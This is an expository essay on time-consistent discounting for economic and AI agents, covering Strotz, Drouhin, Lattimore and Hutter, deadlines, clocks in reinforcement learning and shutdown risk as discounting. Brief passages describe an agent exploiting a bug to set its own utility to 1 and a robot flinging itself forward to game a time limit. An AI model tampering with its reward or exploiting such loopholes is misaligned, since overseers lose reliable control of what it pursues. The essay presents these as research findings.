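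Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, remove the ambiguity by extending the theorem. Their agent has a ranking of entire streams of future consumption for every possible history of past consumption. Any two of the properties still imply the third, and the definitions allow one day's consumption to affect the value of another's. But time invariance now explicitly requires the ranking to be the same after every history, so anyone who thinks that yesterday's wine should affect today's ranking has a good reason to reject time invariance.

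Schwarz prefers to redefine time invariance so that the past shifts along with everything else. Statements A and C then have to agree only when the agent's past is the same on both dates. The drinker's past differs between the two dates, so A and C no longer have to agree, and the theorem no longer follows.

If an AI assistant sends a reminder on Monday but declines to send one on Tuesday, it may care about the day of the week, or it may just dislike sending reminders two days running. Both preferences violate time invariance as Halevy defines it, but an agent with either one can still keep to a plan.

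### The general form of consistent preferences

Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, works out exactly which preferences are consistent when an agent adds up its satisfaction over time. The agent has some capital, which earns interest at a rate r, and it plans its spending up to a final date with no uncertainty. On evaluation date e, it assigns a satisfaction of v(x, p, e) to consuming an amount x on date p. Apart from some technical conditions, this satisfaction can depend on the three quantities in any way at all. Drouhin proves that the agent keeps to its plans, for every interest rate and every amount of capital, exactly when

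v(x, p, e) = α(e) × w(x, p) + γ(p, e).

On a given evaluation date, α(e) multiplies everything by the same positive number, and γ(p, e) is the same however much the agent consumes, so neither affects the agent's choices. Those choices depend only on w(x, p), which can be any dated measure of satisfaction.

The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Under the best plan, consumption on date p grows at the speed (r − Θ)/ρ. Here Θ is the proportional rate at which the value of a little extra consumption falls as the date gets later, and ρ is the proportional rate at which it falls as the agent consumes more.
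2. If plans made on different evaluation dates coincide, this speed can't depend on e, whatever the interest rate. Comparing the case r = 1 with the case r = 0 shows that 1/ρ doesn't depend on e, and then Θ can't either.
3. Θ and ρ describe how the logarithm of the value of extra consumption changes with the date and with the amount. If neither depends on e, changing e can only add a constant to that logarithm, which multiplies the value of extra consumption by some factor α(e).
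4. Adding up the value of extra consumption from zero to x gives the formula, with γ as the leftover constant.

Drouhin's result also shows that the exponential function has no special role in Strotz's weight, B(p) × δ^(p − e). The evaluation date e cancels out, so δ^p can be included in B(p). Drouhin calls the exponential part a mathematical artefact. Consistency requires a constant rate only if one assumes that satisfaction is the same on every date and that weights depend on delay alone. Economists who treat the constant rate as the only consistent one have usually made both assumptions.

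Drouhin gives several examples of consistent preferences without a constant discount rate. In one, a person aged e gives age p a weight of e/p. At 30, this person gives age 60 half the weight of the present, and at 40, two thirds. The ratio between the weights of ages 60 and 61 is always 61 to 60, so the plan for those years doesn't change. In another, the weights rise and fall with the seasons, for someone who enjoys spending more in summer than in winter.

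A person can also weight each year by the chance of living to see it. At 50, the chance of reaching 80 is the chance at birth of reaching 80, divided by the chance at birth of reaching 50. The current age again only divides every weight by the same number. Drouhin credits a 1976 paper by Burness with the proof that such a person is consistent.

The function w(x, p) also allows different rewards to have different schedules of weights, because they can lose value at different times. A bid may be worthless after the auction closes on Friday, while a refund is worth nearly as much on Monday as on Friday. An agent that uses both schedules is consistent as long as neither depends on when the agent evaluates the rewards.

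### Government discount schedules

A discount schedule can be fixed in an official document and still apply to delays measured from the present. In *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, Webb (2026) examines the rates that governments use to compare the costs and benefits of public projects. The United States suggests a constant 2% a year. The United Kingdom uses 3.5% for delays of up to 30 years, 3% for delays of 31 to 75 years and 2.5% beyond that. Webb asks what principle could justify keeping such a schedule as the officials who apply it and their tastes change.

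The answer relies on comparing periods. Suppose a government can improve some outcome, such as air quality, either during one period or during another. Its choice reveals which period carries more weight. Webb states two axioms about these weights:

- Time tradeoff invariance: if two periods carry equal weight today, then the corresponding periods ten years later carry equal weight for whoever decides in ten years' time. (The same goes for any other shift.)
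- Time tradeoff consistency: if two periods carry equal weight today, then those same calendar periods still carry equal weight when someone judges them later.

Given some basic conditions, time tradeoff invariance holds exactly when every official applies the same delay-based schedule to their own current tastes. If time tradeoff consistency also holds, that schedule must have a constant rate. The American schedule satisfies both axioms, but the British one violates time tradeoff consistency.

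For example, suppose a British project can deliver benefits of 100 in 2066 or 103.2 in 2067, and each official rate applies to the years within its band. When officials plan in 2026, the year between the two dates falls in the 3% band, so the later benefit is worth 100.2 in 2066 terms and they plan to wait. In 2066, the same year falls in the 3.5% band, so the later benefit is worth 99.7 and officials choose the earlier benefit.

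The government could avoid this by attaching the bands to calendar years, with 3.5% up to 2056, 3% from then until 2101 and 2.5% afterwards. Officials in 2066 would then discount the coming year at 3%, as their predecessors had planned. This schedule satisfies time tradeoff consistency but not time tradeoff invariance. A new government might still cancel a project because it cares less about clean air. Webb's axioms apply to the weighting of periods and allow tastes to change.

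### Choosing a starting date

Attaching the British bands to the calendar requires a reason for ending the 3.5% band in 2056 rather than 2050 or 2060. The hyperbola also needs a reason for its starting date. If delays are counted from day 0, the agent with k = 0.2 waits for the 110 on day 31. If they are counted from day 30, the agent prefers the 100 on every date, including day 0. Both agents are consistent, so consistency doesn't determine which starting date is right.

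The question doesn't arise with a constant rate, which gives the same choices from any starting date. Callender thinks the best case for exponential discounting combines Strotz's result with an assumption that discounting shouldn't be arbitrary, but rejects that case too.

The worry applies to curves that need a starting point, and many fixed-date schedules don't need one. The Friday agent's weights would be the same if the agent had started work on Monday or a year earlier. The only special date is the deadline, which comes from the task. Similarly, the rates for Rasmusen's daughter change in 2015 because of how old she will be then.

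Sometimes an event supplies the starting date. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner divides the money equally, and over the next ten years Ada, who is impatient, spends much more of her share than Bertha, who is patient. If the planner then starts counting time from the new date, the past is irrelevant, and the planner takes some of Bertha's savings to make the sisters' holdings equal again. A planner who still counts from the day of the bequest leaves Bertha's money alone. Millner and Heal expect most people to side with Bertha, and the day of the bequest is hardly an arbitrary starting date here.

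Millner and Heal contrast the twins with a country that finds enough oil to last for generations, where the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. No generation has to accept its predecessors' starting date, so Millner and Heal expect each one to count from its own present. They offer this as a prediction, without endorsing it. A designer who wants an AI agent to use a declining discount rate while managing something for a very long time would have to pick a starting date, and could not defend that date by appealing to consistency.

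Fixed-date weights also require the agent to know the date. An agent with delay-based weights only has to know how long it will wait, and it can use the same weights at any age. Feigenbaum suggests that human brains may discount by delay because this is simpler. However, *Four Score and Seven Years from Now* reports that people discount much less when told that a reward will arrive "on October 17" than when told "in six months", and that dates also make their discount function look markedly less hyperbolic.

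## The proof for reward-maximising agents, and two kinds of deadline

Halevy's theorem is about choices between single rewards on known dates. An AI agent chooses between policies, whose rewards may depend on chance and on what the agent observes. Lattimore and Hutter prove which weights make such an agent stick to its plans.

### The theorem and its proof

In Lattimore and Hutter's model, the agent may use a different list of weights, called a discount vector, at every step. The vector for step e holds a weight w(e, p) for each payoff date p from e onwards. Vectors for different steps need not be related, so an agent could be patient on odd-numbered steps and impatient on even-numbered ones. At each step, the agent finds the best policy according to its current vector and takes the action that policy prescribes.

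The agent is consistent if its vectors agree on which policies are best in every possible environment. Agreement in one environment isn't enough, because many environments never reveal an inconsistency. For example, if the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 can choose between 100 on day 30 and 200 on day 31, it prefers the 200 no matter which day it evaluates the choice.

The theorem says that the agent is consistent exactly when each later vector is a rescaling of the first one over the remaining dates. That is, for every step e there is a positive number α(e) such that

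w(e, p) = α(e) × w(1, p) for every p from e onwards.

One direction of the proof is short. At step e the agent can no longer affect earlier rewards, so a rescaled vector multiplies the value of every remaining policy by α(e), which leaves the best policy the same.

For the other direction, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, take any agent whose discount vectors are not rescalings of one another and construct an environment in which its preferences are dynamically inconsistent.

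1. Suppose one vector gives some date a positive weight and another gives it zero. Offer the agent a choice between a reward of 1 on that date and nothing at all. The first vector favours the reward and the other is indifferent, so they disagree about which policies are best. In a consistent agent, the two vectors must therefore have their zeros on the same dates.
2. Suppose the zeros match but the vector for step e is still not a rescaling of the first. Then there are two dates, p and q, for which the ratio w(e, q)/w(e, p) differs from w(1, q)/w(1, p).
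3. As in Strotz's derivation, offer the agent a reward of x on date p or a reward of y on date q, with x/y between the two ratios. It prefers one reward according to the first vector and the other according to the vector for step e.

(The model limits rewards to the range from 0 to 1. If x or y is too large, dividing both by the same number solves the problem.)

The choice between 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 31 is an environment of this kind for the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2.

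Strotz's result is the special case in which weights depend only on delay. The vector for step 1 is then D(p − 1) and the vector for step 2 is D(p − 2). The theorem requires D(p − 2) = α(2) × D(p − 1) for every p from 2 onwards, so each extra step of delay multiplies the weight by 1/α(2), which is exponential discounting.

AI researchers sometimes state the special case as if it were the general one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), which is about inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, treats exponential discounting as the only consistent kind because it defines consistency as stationarity, meaning that the ranking of two reward sequences must stay the same when both start later. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses the wider result. Its weights depend on the step number, and at each step the agent divides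 them by a normalising sum, which is a rescaling that the theorem allows.

### A rolling horizon and a fixed deadline

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the harm of inconsistency with an agent that can stop once, at any step. Stopping at step t gives a reward of t/(t + 1), which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3. The agent gets no reward before or after it stops.

Suppose the agent has a two-step rolling horizon, so that it counts only the rewards at the current step and the next one, both in full. At step 1 it prefers to wait and collect 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 the 3/4 available at step 3 is within its horizon, so it prefers to wait again. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent never collects a reward and earns nothing.

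An agent with a fixed deadline at the end of step 10 plans from the start to stop at step 10. It does so, and earns 10/11.

| Step | Payment for stopping now | Plan with a two-step rolling horizon | Plan with a deadline at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | stop at step 2 for 2/3 | stop at step 10 for 10/11 |
| 2 | 2/3 | stop at step 3 for 3/4 | stop at step 10 for 10/11 |
| 9 | 9/10 | stop at step 10 for 10/11 | stop at step 10 for 10/11 |
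| 10 | 10/11 | stop at step 11 for 11/12 | stop now for 10/11 |
| 11 | 11/12 | stop at step 12 for 12/13 | none, as the agent has stopped |

A longer window doesn't help. With a window of 24 steps, the agent always plans to stop 23 steps later, so it never stops. With a window of one step, it takes the 1/2 immediately, so here the most short-sighted agent does better than any agent with a longer rolling horizon. An agent that discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.95 waits until step 4, takes 4/5 and never revises its plan.

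Consistent weights don't guarantee a sensible result either. An agent that weights every step equally forever satisfies the theorem's formula but has no best policy in this environment, because stopping one step later always gives more reward and never stopping gives none. Lattimore and Hutter exclude such cases by assuming that the weighted rewards still available after step t approach zero as t grows.

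Programs for two-player games often search a fixed number of moves ahead, which gives them a rolling horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious problems, presumably because few games reward endless postponement. An agent that knew its own weights could plan around its later selves, and they model this planning as a game between those selves.

The fixed deadline has a drawback of its own. Suppose something prevents the agent from stopping by step 10. At step 11 all its weights are zero, so every policy has a value of zero and its preferences no longer say what to do. It isn't inconsistent, since it has no preferences left that could conflict with its earlier ones. But an agent that has missed an auction might send the bid anyway, shut down, or do anything else, depending on how its program breaks ties. (The 2011 version of the model rules this out by requiring every vector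 to give some future date a positive weight. The 2013 version drops the requirement.)

A designer who cares what happens after the deadline has to include it in the objective, for example by giving later steps a weight of 0.001. The agent is still consistent if this weight is tied to fixed dates, and in the stopping example it still stops at step 10. However, rewards after the deadline then also affect the agent's choices before it, so a large enough later reward could outweigh a small earlier one.

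### Simulated agents

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several discount functions on a simulated agent that knows exactly how its environment works. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or move one place along a chain that gave a reward of 1,000 after six moves in a row. Taking the 4 sent it back to the start of the chain. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792 and always moving along the chain earned 33,000. The researchers called an action inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

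They tested exponential discounting with ten discount factors and found no inconsistent actions with any of them. The agent took the small reward at factors up to 0.4 and went for the large one at 0.6 and above. At 0.5 it wavered between the two, which they attribute to errors in its approximate search for the best plan.

They also tried hyperbolic discounting at eleven settings of its constant, κ. The agent behaved consistently at ten of them, but at κ = 1.8 all 200 of its actions were inconsistent. At every step it planned to take the reward of 4 now and start along the chain on the next step, so it never started and earned 792. The ten consistent settings are compatible with the theorem, because an inconsistent discount function need only produce inconsistent behaviour in some environments.

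Finally, they gave payoff date p a weight of 1/p^1.01, counting from the start of the run. The agent took small rewards for about 100 steps, then began to alternate, and then always went for the large reward, for a total reward of 15,412. None of its actions was inconsistent. These weights fall more and more slowly, so the agent becomes more patient as the run goes on, and its earlier plans already allow for that.

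These results agree qualitatively with the theory, but the numbers don't fit the formulas Lamont and colleagues give. In their hyperbolic formula, a larger κ means more impatience, yet they report that the agent became far-sighted when κ rose above 1.8. At κ = 1.8, the formula also implies that postponing the 1000 by one step loses about 15 and gains only 4, so the agent should have started immediately. The agent that grows more patient should also have started immediately. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about when procrastination begins.

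The pattern is easy to reproduce by hand. Suppose the hyperbolic agent has k = 1 and looks eight steps ahead, and the reward at the end of the chain is 120 instead of 1000. Starting at once is worth 21.1 to the agent, taking one reward of 4 first is worth 21.6, and taking two is worth 21.0. It therefore takes one reward of 4 and plans to start on the next step, but then it repeats the calculation and gets the same result.

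### Weights that are almost consistent

Real computers round numbers, so an agent's vectors will rarely be exact rescalings of each other. Lattimore and Hutter prove that small errors cause only small losses. The loss, or regret, is the value of the best policy minus the value of what the agent does as it reconsiders at every step, with both values measured by the first step's weights.

The distance between two vectors is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights over the dates that both cover. In an environment that ends after finitely many steps, the regret is at most

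distance(1, 2) + distance(2, 3) + distance(3, 4) + …

up to the end. (If the environment goes on forever, the sum can stop at a step after which at most some small value ε remains, and ε is added to the bound.)

Since no reward exceeds 1, switching from the first vector to the second changes the measured gap between the first plan and the agent's actual behaviour by at most the distance between the vectors. Under the second vector, the plan the agent makes at step 2 is at least as good as the rest of its first plan. The regret is therefore at most distance(1, 2) plus the gap between the second plan and the agent's actual behaviour, measured by the second vector. Repeating the argument at every step adds the other distances.

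Suppose an agent works for 1,000 steps with fixed-date weights, and rounding shifts each weight by at most one billionth of the maximum weight. Two successive weight vectors then differ by at most two billionths of that maximum at each remaining date. If the reward for a single step can be up to 1, summing these differences over the remaining dates at every step gives a regret of at most about 0.001. For an agent that discounts exponentially from the present, the vectors must first be put on a common scale, which doesn't affect its choices.

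The same bound covers an agent with good weights that can only plan N steps ahead. Its regret is at most roughly the sum of the weights for dates between N and 2N. For an exponential agent with a factor of 0.95, this is about 0.1 when N is 100 and under 0.001 when N is 200. A limited search therefore does little harm if the weights beyond its limit are tiny. In the stopping example, the agent gives full weight to the last step in its window and none to the step after, so successive vectors are a distance of 1 apart. The bound on regret is then 2, and the agent loses the 2/3 it planned to collect. Lattimore and Hutter also construct an environment in which the regret almost reaches the bound, so no general bound could be much lower.

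### Any reward that depends on the date

An objective can depend on time in ways other than discounting. An agent may earn more for answering calls at night, or lose points for running machinery on Sundays. Lattimore and Hutter's rewards can already depend on the agent's history, which includes the number of steps so far. In one of their examples, the agent prefers pizza to Chinese food but dislikes eating the same thing two evenings in a row, much like Schwarz's wine drinker.

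The most general version uses no weights. Suppose an agent has a utility function U that assigns a number to every complete history of dated events. U can depend on the dates in any way, but U itself never changes. The agent has beliefs about how its environment responds to its actions, updates them by Bayes' rule, and at the start adopts a policy with the highest expected utility. It will then never have a reason to leave that policy in any situation the policy had a positive probability of reaching.

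Suppose the agent did have such a reason. In some situation that had a probability of 0.1 under its policy, a different continuation would raise its expected utility by 5. Then at the start it could have adopted a policy that switched to the new continuation in that situation and was the same everywhere else. Its expected utility would have been 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 higher, so the original policy wasn't the best one. The same contradiction follows for any positive probability and any improvement.

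The probability has to be positive. If an agent is certain that an auction closes at 17:00 on Friday, its policy may prescribe anything for the case where it arrives on Saturday and finds the auction still open, because that part of the policy adds nothing to expected utility. *Inertial Updating* (2023) calls this lack of guidance on zero-probability events a major drawback of the standard model.

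Dynamic consistency also depends on how an agent updates its beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a supplier will miss a deadline, and should cancel the order only if the chance exceeds 85%. A warning that is right 80% of the time raises the chance to 80%, so the best policy is to keep the order even after a warning. If the agent overreacts and puts the chance at 90%, it will cancel, although its utility function hasn't changed. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) review Ghirardato's 2002 theorem that, under some technical conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule.

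The argument also assumes that U stays the same, but an agent that can edit its own program could change it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug through which it can set its utility permanently to 1. They prove that the ability to make such changes is harmless if the agent foresees their consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. By that function, it would be bad for the agent to stop trying to win at chess. An agent with a Friday deadline would likewise have no reason to move the deadline to Monday, since its current function gives no credit for work done on Monday. If the agent instead judged the future by whatever function it would have by then, both changes would look attractive.

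### Putting the clock into the state

Most reinforcement learning methods assume a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible reward and next state. A date-dependent reward breaks this assumption if the state leaves out the date. For example, submitting a bid might earn a reward of 10 on Thursday and 0 on Saturday, even though nothing else has changed.

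Adding the clock to the state solves this. The old state s becomes the pair (s, t), and every action leads from (s, t) to some (s′, t + 1). The reward now depends only on the state and the action, so the problem is an ordinary decision process again. *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (2021) uses this construction to apply a method for unchanging environments to ones that change with time.

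For some objectives, calculating rewards requires more information than the time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2023) observes that any utility function over histories can be turned into rewards by defining each reward as the change in utility from the latest step. Calculating that change may require the whole history, though a deadline requires only the time, and a dislike of eating pizza two nights running requires remembering only yesterday's dinner.

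When the task has a known last step, the agent can find its best policy by backward induction, working from the last step to the first. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a small problem that illustrates this. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay, for a reward of 0, or jump to state B, for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it receives a reward of −1 for every step there. Suppose the task lasts three steps.

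| Step | Value of staying in A | Value of jumping from A | Best action in A | Value of being in A | Value of being in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | jump | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | stay | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | stay | 1 | −3 |

Step 3 is the last step, so jumping is best there. At step 2, the agent adds each action's immediate reward to the step 3 value of the state it leads to, which is given in the first row of the table. At step 1, it does the same with the values from step 2. The best policy is to stay at steps 1 and 2 and jump at step 3, for a total reward of 1. The agent keeps to this policy because its planning at step 1 already includes the calculation it would do at step 2.

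The only change needed for fixed-date discounting is that the agent multiplies the value of the next state by W(t + 1)/W(t), the ratio of the next date's weight to the current date's. Moghimi and colleagues prove that backward induction with this change finds the best policy for any discount function that never increases, as long as the last step is known. They extend the proof to risk-averse agents.

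They also compared two hyperbolic agents on 50 Atari video games. One counted time from the start of the game, and the other, built on Fedus and colleagues' design, restarted the count at each moment. The agent that counted from the start did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. It kept a considerable advantage over a version of the other agent that was also given the time, so the benefit didn't come only from the extra information. The researchers ran each game only three times per agent, which makes the results for single games unreliable, but the overall difference is large.

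Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, let the environment, the rewards and the discount factor change with time. The discount factor may exceed 1 at some steps, as it did for savers in Japan under negative interest rates. They prove that a best policy still exists, provided the rewards stay bounded and their weights have a finite sum. In their tests on a grid whose rules changed over time, a standard learning algorithm failed to find the best route, but versions that kept track of time found it.

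Chen and Allen use "time consistency" differently, to mean that the same action stays best in the same state at every step. The agent that stays twice and then jumps is inconsistent in their sense, although it follows its plan exactly.

### When the agent cannot see the clock

Control theorists had long known that an agent with limited time needs to know how much is left. Pardo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked this. The field's standard test environments cut each attempt off after a fixed number of steps but gave the agent no clock.

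Without a clock, the agent can't tell step 1 from step 3 in the jumping problem, so it can't plan to stay twice and then jump. Jumping whenever it is in A earns 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and jumping at random also loses on average, so it does best to stay and earn nothing. In a two-step task, however, an agent that tosses a coin at each step earns 1/4 on average, so Pardo and colleagues are not quite right that staying is best for any task longer than one step.

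An agent that can't tell one step from another may also seem to have a reason to abandon its plan, even if its utility function is fixed. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, with payoffs as in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025). A driver comes to two junctions that look identical and can't remember whether they have already passed one. Exiting at the first pays 0, exiting at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. A driver who must do the same thing at both junctions should plan to drive on, since that pays 1 and exiting pays 0. But on reaching a junction, they may reason that it is equally likely to be either one, so exiting pays 2 on average.

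The conflict disappears if the driver can randomise. The best advance plan is to continue with a probability of 2/3 at each junction, which is worth 4/3. A driver following this plan who reaches a junction should think there is a 60% chance that it is the first. If they assume that they will follow the plan at the other junction, continuing and exiting are both worth 1.6, so they have no reason to deviate. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) cites Aumann and colleagues' general result that the best advance plan is also best at the moment of action. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) recommends that AI agents judge their actions by the advance plan in any case. A clock prevents the problem, because an agent that knows how many actions it has taken can always tell the junctions apart, as *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) notes.

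A hidden clock also disrupts learning. What looks to the agent like the same state sometimes leads to further rewards and sometimes to an abrupt end, so the agent learns an average that is wrong in both cases. Pardo and colleagues demonstrated this on a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points, where each move carried a 1-point penalty and each attempt lasted three steps. The agent without a clock always set off for the nearest goal, even when it was too far to reach. An agent that could see the remaining time stayed put in those cases and avoided the penalty for moving.

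They then tried 19 simulated tasks of movement and control, adding the remaining time to the agent's input as a single number. On several of them the agent learned better and more reliably, especially when it didn't discount, which often made learning without a clock break down. (*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) makes a similar comparison with language models, telling some the time limit once and showing others the remaining time at every turn.)

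One agent with a clock controlled a hopping robot and learned to throw the robot forward just before time ran out. This gained some extra distance, and the fall didn't count because it would have come after the deadline. The behaviour is consistent and correct by the agent's objective, but it would be a bad way to run a robot that has to keep working the next day.

Whether to show the agent the clock therefore depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If researchers impose a limit only to give the agent more varied practice, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the agent treat the cut-off as an interruption. When time runs out, it should add its estimate of the reward it would have earned by continuing, instead of counting future reward as zero. The hopping robot, trained this way on attempts of 200 steps, kept going for at least a million steps.

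*Gymnasium* (2024), a widely used interface for training environments, makes the distinction explicit by sending one signal when a task has ended and another when time has merely run out. A racing agent that receives the first signal should learn to drive the best possible race of that exact length, while one that receives the second should learn to drive as if the race went on. *Jaxnasium* (2026) follows the same convention and saves the last observation before a cut-off so that the agent can estimate what would have come next.

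## The view that time should count only through its effects

Weights on calendar dates keep an agent consistent whatever their shape, but the agent may have no good reason to use them. Some philosophers and economists think that a rational agent does no pure discounting, which means giving a reward less weight merely because of when it arrives. Such an agent can still prefer 100 today to 110 tomorrow for other reasons, which is called impure discounting. It may doubt that anyone will pay the 110, have a good use for the 100 in the meantime, or find it hard to judge what the 110 will be worth to it.

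Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, calls people who hold this view time neutralists. They argue mainly that nearness is an arbitrary reason for preferring something. Greene imagines someone who chooses one cookie now over two tomorrow, mainly because it comes sooner. This person expects less pleasure overall and gains only by having it earlier.

Greaves (2017) gives an argument from regret in *Discounting for Public Policy*. Ben enjoys every doughnut equally, but he discounts future doughnuts by 60% a day and past ones not at all. On Monday he values one doughnut on Tuesday at 0.4 and two on Wednesday at 0.32, so he chooses the one. By Wednesday he thinks two would have been better, as he could have foreseen on Monday.

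Ben never abandons a plan, because he changes his mind only when it is too late to act. Greaves considers this arguably less bad than making a plan while knowing that one will try to back out of it. Ben could avoid the regret by extending his exponential curve into the past, but then last week's doughnut would count for more than today's. Greaves rejects as absurd the equivalent claim that past deaths were worse than present ones.

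### Traeger's argument from attitudes to risk

*Once Upon a Time Preference* (Traeger, 2012) uses no ethical premises in its argument against pure discounting. It starts from a kind of caution that the usual weighted sum leaves out. Suppose an employee is indifferent between a contract with a short holiday in each of two years and one with a long holiday in the first year and none in the second. A coin toss would give them either a long holiday followed by a short one, or a short holiday followed by none. The toss offers the same satisfaction on average, but the total could be higher or lower. If the employee prefers either contract to the toss, Traeger calls them intertemporally risk-averse.

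Traeger combines this caution with two other conditions. Risk stationarity requires an agent to rank gambles the same way no matter when it faces them. Timing indifference requires the agent not to care when it learns the result of a gamble if it can't use the information.

These conditions conflict if the agent discounts. Suppose an agent values a gamble over satisfaction z at −(1/ξ) × ln E[e^(−ξz)], where E is the average over possible results and ξ measures aversion to risk. With ξ = 0.1, a coin toss between 10 and 0 is worth 3.80 to the agent, less than the average of 5. Suppose the agent also halves the value of satisfaction for each day of waiting. A coin toss will decide whether it gets 10 or 0 tomorrow.

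- If the toss happens tomorrow, the gamble will be worth 3.80 then, which is 1.90 today.
- If the toss happens today, the agent faces a gamble between present values of 5 and 0. The stakes are smaller, so caution costs it less, and the gamble is worth 2.19.

The agent would therefore pay for an earlier toss, although it gains nothing from knowing the result sooner. It could avoid this by halving ξ each day. Tomorrow's toss would then be worth 4.38 tomorrow and 2.19 today. But the agent would violate risk stationarity. Given a choice between a certain 4 and an immediate toss for 10 or 0, it would take the 4 if asked today and the toss if asked tomorrow. Traeger proves that, given some standard axioms, a risk-averse agent can meet both conditions only if its discount factor is 1.

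This conclusion doesn't apply to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which maximises the average of a discounted sum. Such an agent has no aversion to this kind of risk (ξ = 0), so it satisfies both conditions with any discount factor. Traeger replies that the agent's pure discounting is fragile, since the slightest risk aversion would bring the conflict back. That is a reason to distrust the agent's preferences, but it doesn't make them inconsistent.

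A risk-averse agent can also keep its pure discounting by giving up risk stationarity. Traeger shows that the agent will still follow its plans if its discount factors are tied to calendar dates rather than delays. Anyone who accepts fixed-date weights has already given up stationarity for riskless rewards, so giving it up for risky ones is a small further concession. The theorem is a bigger problem for people who defend a constant discount rate because they find stationarity compelling.

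An agent that meets all of Traeger's conditions may still give the future less weight, because the future is usually more uncertain. With ξ = 0.1, a guaranteed 5 is worth 5, a coin toss between 2 and 8 is worth 4.56, and a coin toss between 0 and 10 is worth 3.80. If the agent faces these on three successive days, it acts as if it weighted their shared expected value of 5 by 1, 0.91 and 0.76. Unlike pure discounting, this effect shrinks if the agent finds a way to make the future less uncertain.

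### Leaving discounting to the environment

Legg and Hutter made a related proposal for AI in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as the ability to earn rewards across a wide range of environments. A discount function in the definition would favour agents with one particular degree of patience. They instead add up rewards without discounting and consider only environments where the total can't exceed 1. How patient an agent should be then depends on its environment. It should hurry if the available rewards shrink at every step, and wait if the only reward comes at step 1,000.

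Limiting the total doesn't guarantee that the agent has a best policy. In Lattimore and Hutter's stopping problem, stopping at step t earns t/(t + 1), so an agent that doesn't discount has no best policy because stopping one step later always earns more. Greene's one reservation about time neutrality concerns a similar puzzle, which Koopmans called the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Greene would allow at most a very slight preference for the near future, and only for someone who lives forever.

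A real agent can't count on running forever. If each further step in the stopping problem brings a 1% chance that someone shuts the agent down first, it does best to stop at step 9 or step 10, which are equally good. It reaches this answer without any discounting in its preferences.

### A known chance of shutdown

Suppose that at every step someone shuts the agent down with probability h, after which it collects nothing. The agent survives d steps with probability (1 − h)^d, so a reward of r after d steps is worth (1 − h)^d × r on average. This is exponential discounting with δ = 1 − h. An agent facing a 5% daily risk of shutdown therefore makes the same choices as an exponential agent with a daily discount factor of 0.95.

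The danger may be to the reward rather than the agent. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows might come and eat them. If the crows are equally likely to arrive at any moment, the bird should discount the berries at a constant rate. It may also have reason to discount them because waiting uses energy and means missing food elsewhere.

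If a risk varies over time in a known way, the bird's discount rate changes, but Dasgupta and Maskin point out that its plans do not.

### An unknown chance of shutdown

People's choices often look hyperbolic, which a known constant risk can't explain. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that a constant risk can explain them if the agent doesn't know how large it is. (The hazard rate is the chance of losing the reward per unit of time.)

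For example, suppose the daily chance of shutdown is either 2% or 50%, and the agent thinks these equally likely. Its chance of surviving the first day is 74%. If it survives, the daily chance of shutdown is probably 2%, so its chance of surviving the next day is 82%. The agent can work this out in advance, so it discounts the second day less than the first.

A particular spread of possible risks gives an exact hyperbola. Let λ be the hazard rate per day, so that the chance of surviving t days is e^(−λt) when λ is known. Suppose the agent's initial beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, which has the density 10e^(−10λ). Averaging over all the possible values of λ gives the chance of surviving to day t:

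S(t) = ∫ 10e^(−10λ) × e^(−λt) dλ = 10/(10 + t) = 1/(1 + 0.1t), with the integral running from 0 to infinity.

Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting* that this is also a discount function because a reward with a 60% chance of arriving is worth 60% of its full value.

On day 0, then, the agent gives day 10 a weight of 1/2 and day 12 a weight of 1/2.2. If it is still running on day 10, it should use Bayes' rule to multiply the old density by e^(−10λ), which gives more credence to values of λ that made survival likely. The new density is 20e^(−20λ), with a mean of 0.05, and the chance of surviving another d days is 20/(20 + d). For day 12 this is 20/22, or about 0.91, the same as the ratio of the agent's day 0 weights for day 12 and day 10 (2/2.2). An agent that applied the original hyperbola afresh from day 10 would give day 12 a weight of only 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

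The table shows both agents choosing between 100 on day 10 and 115 on day 12.

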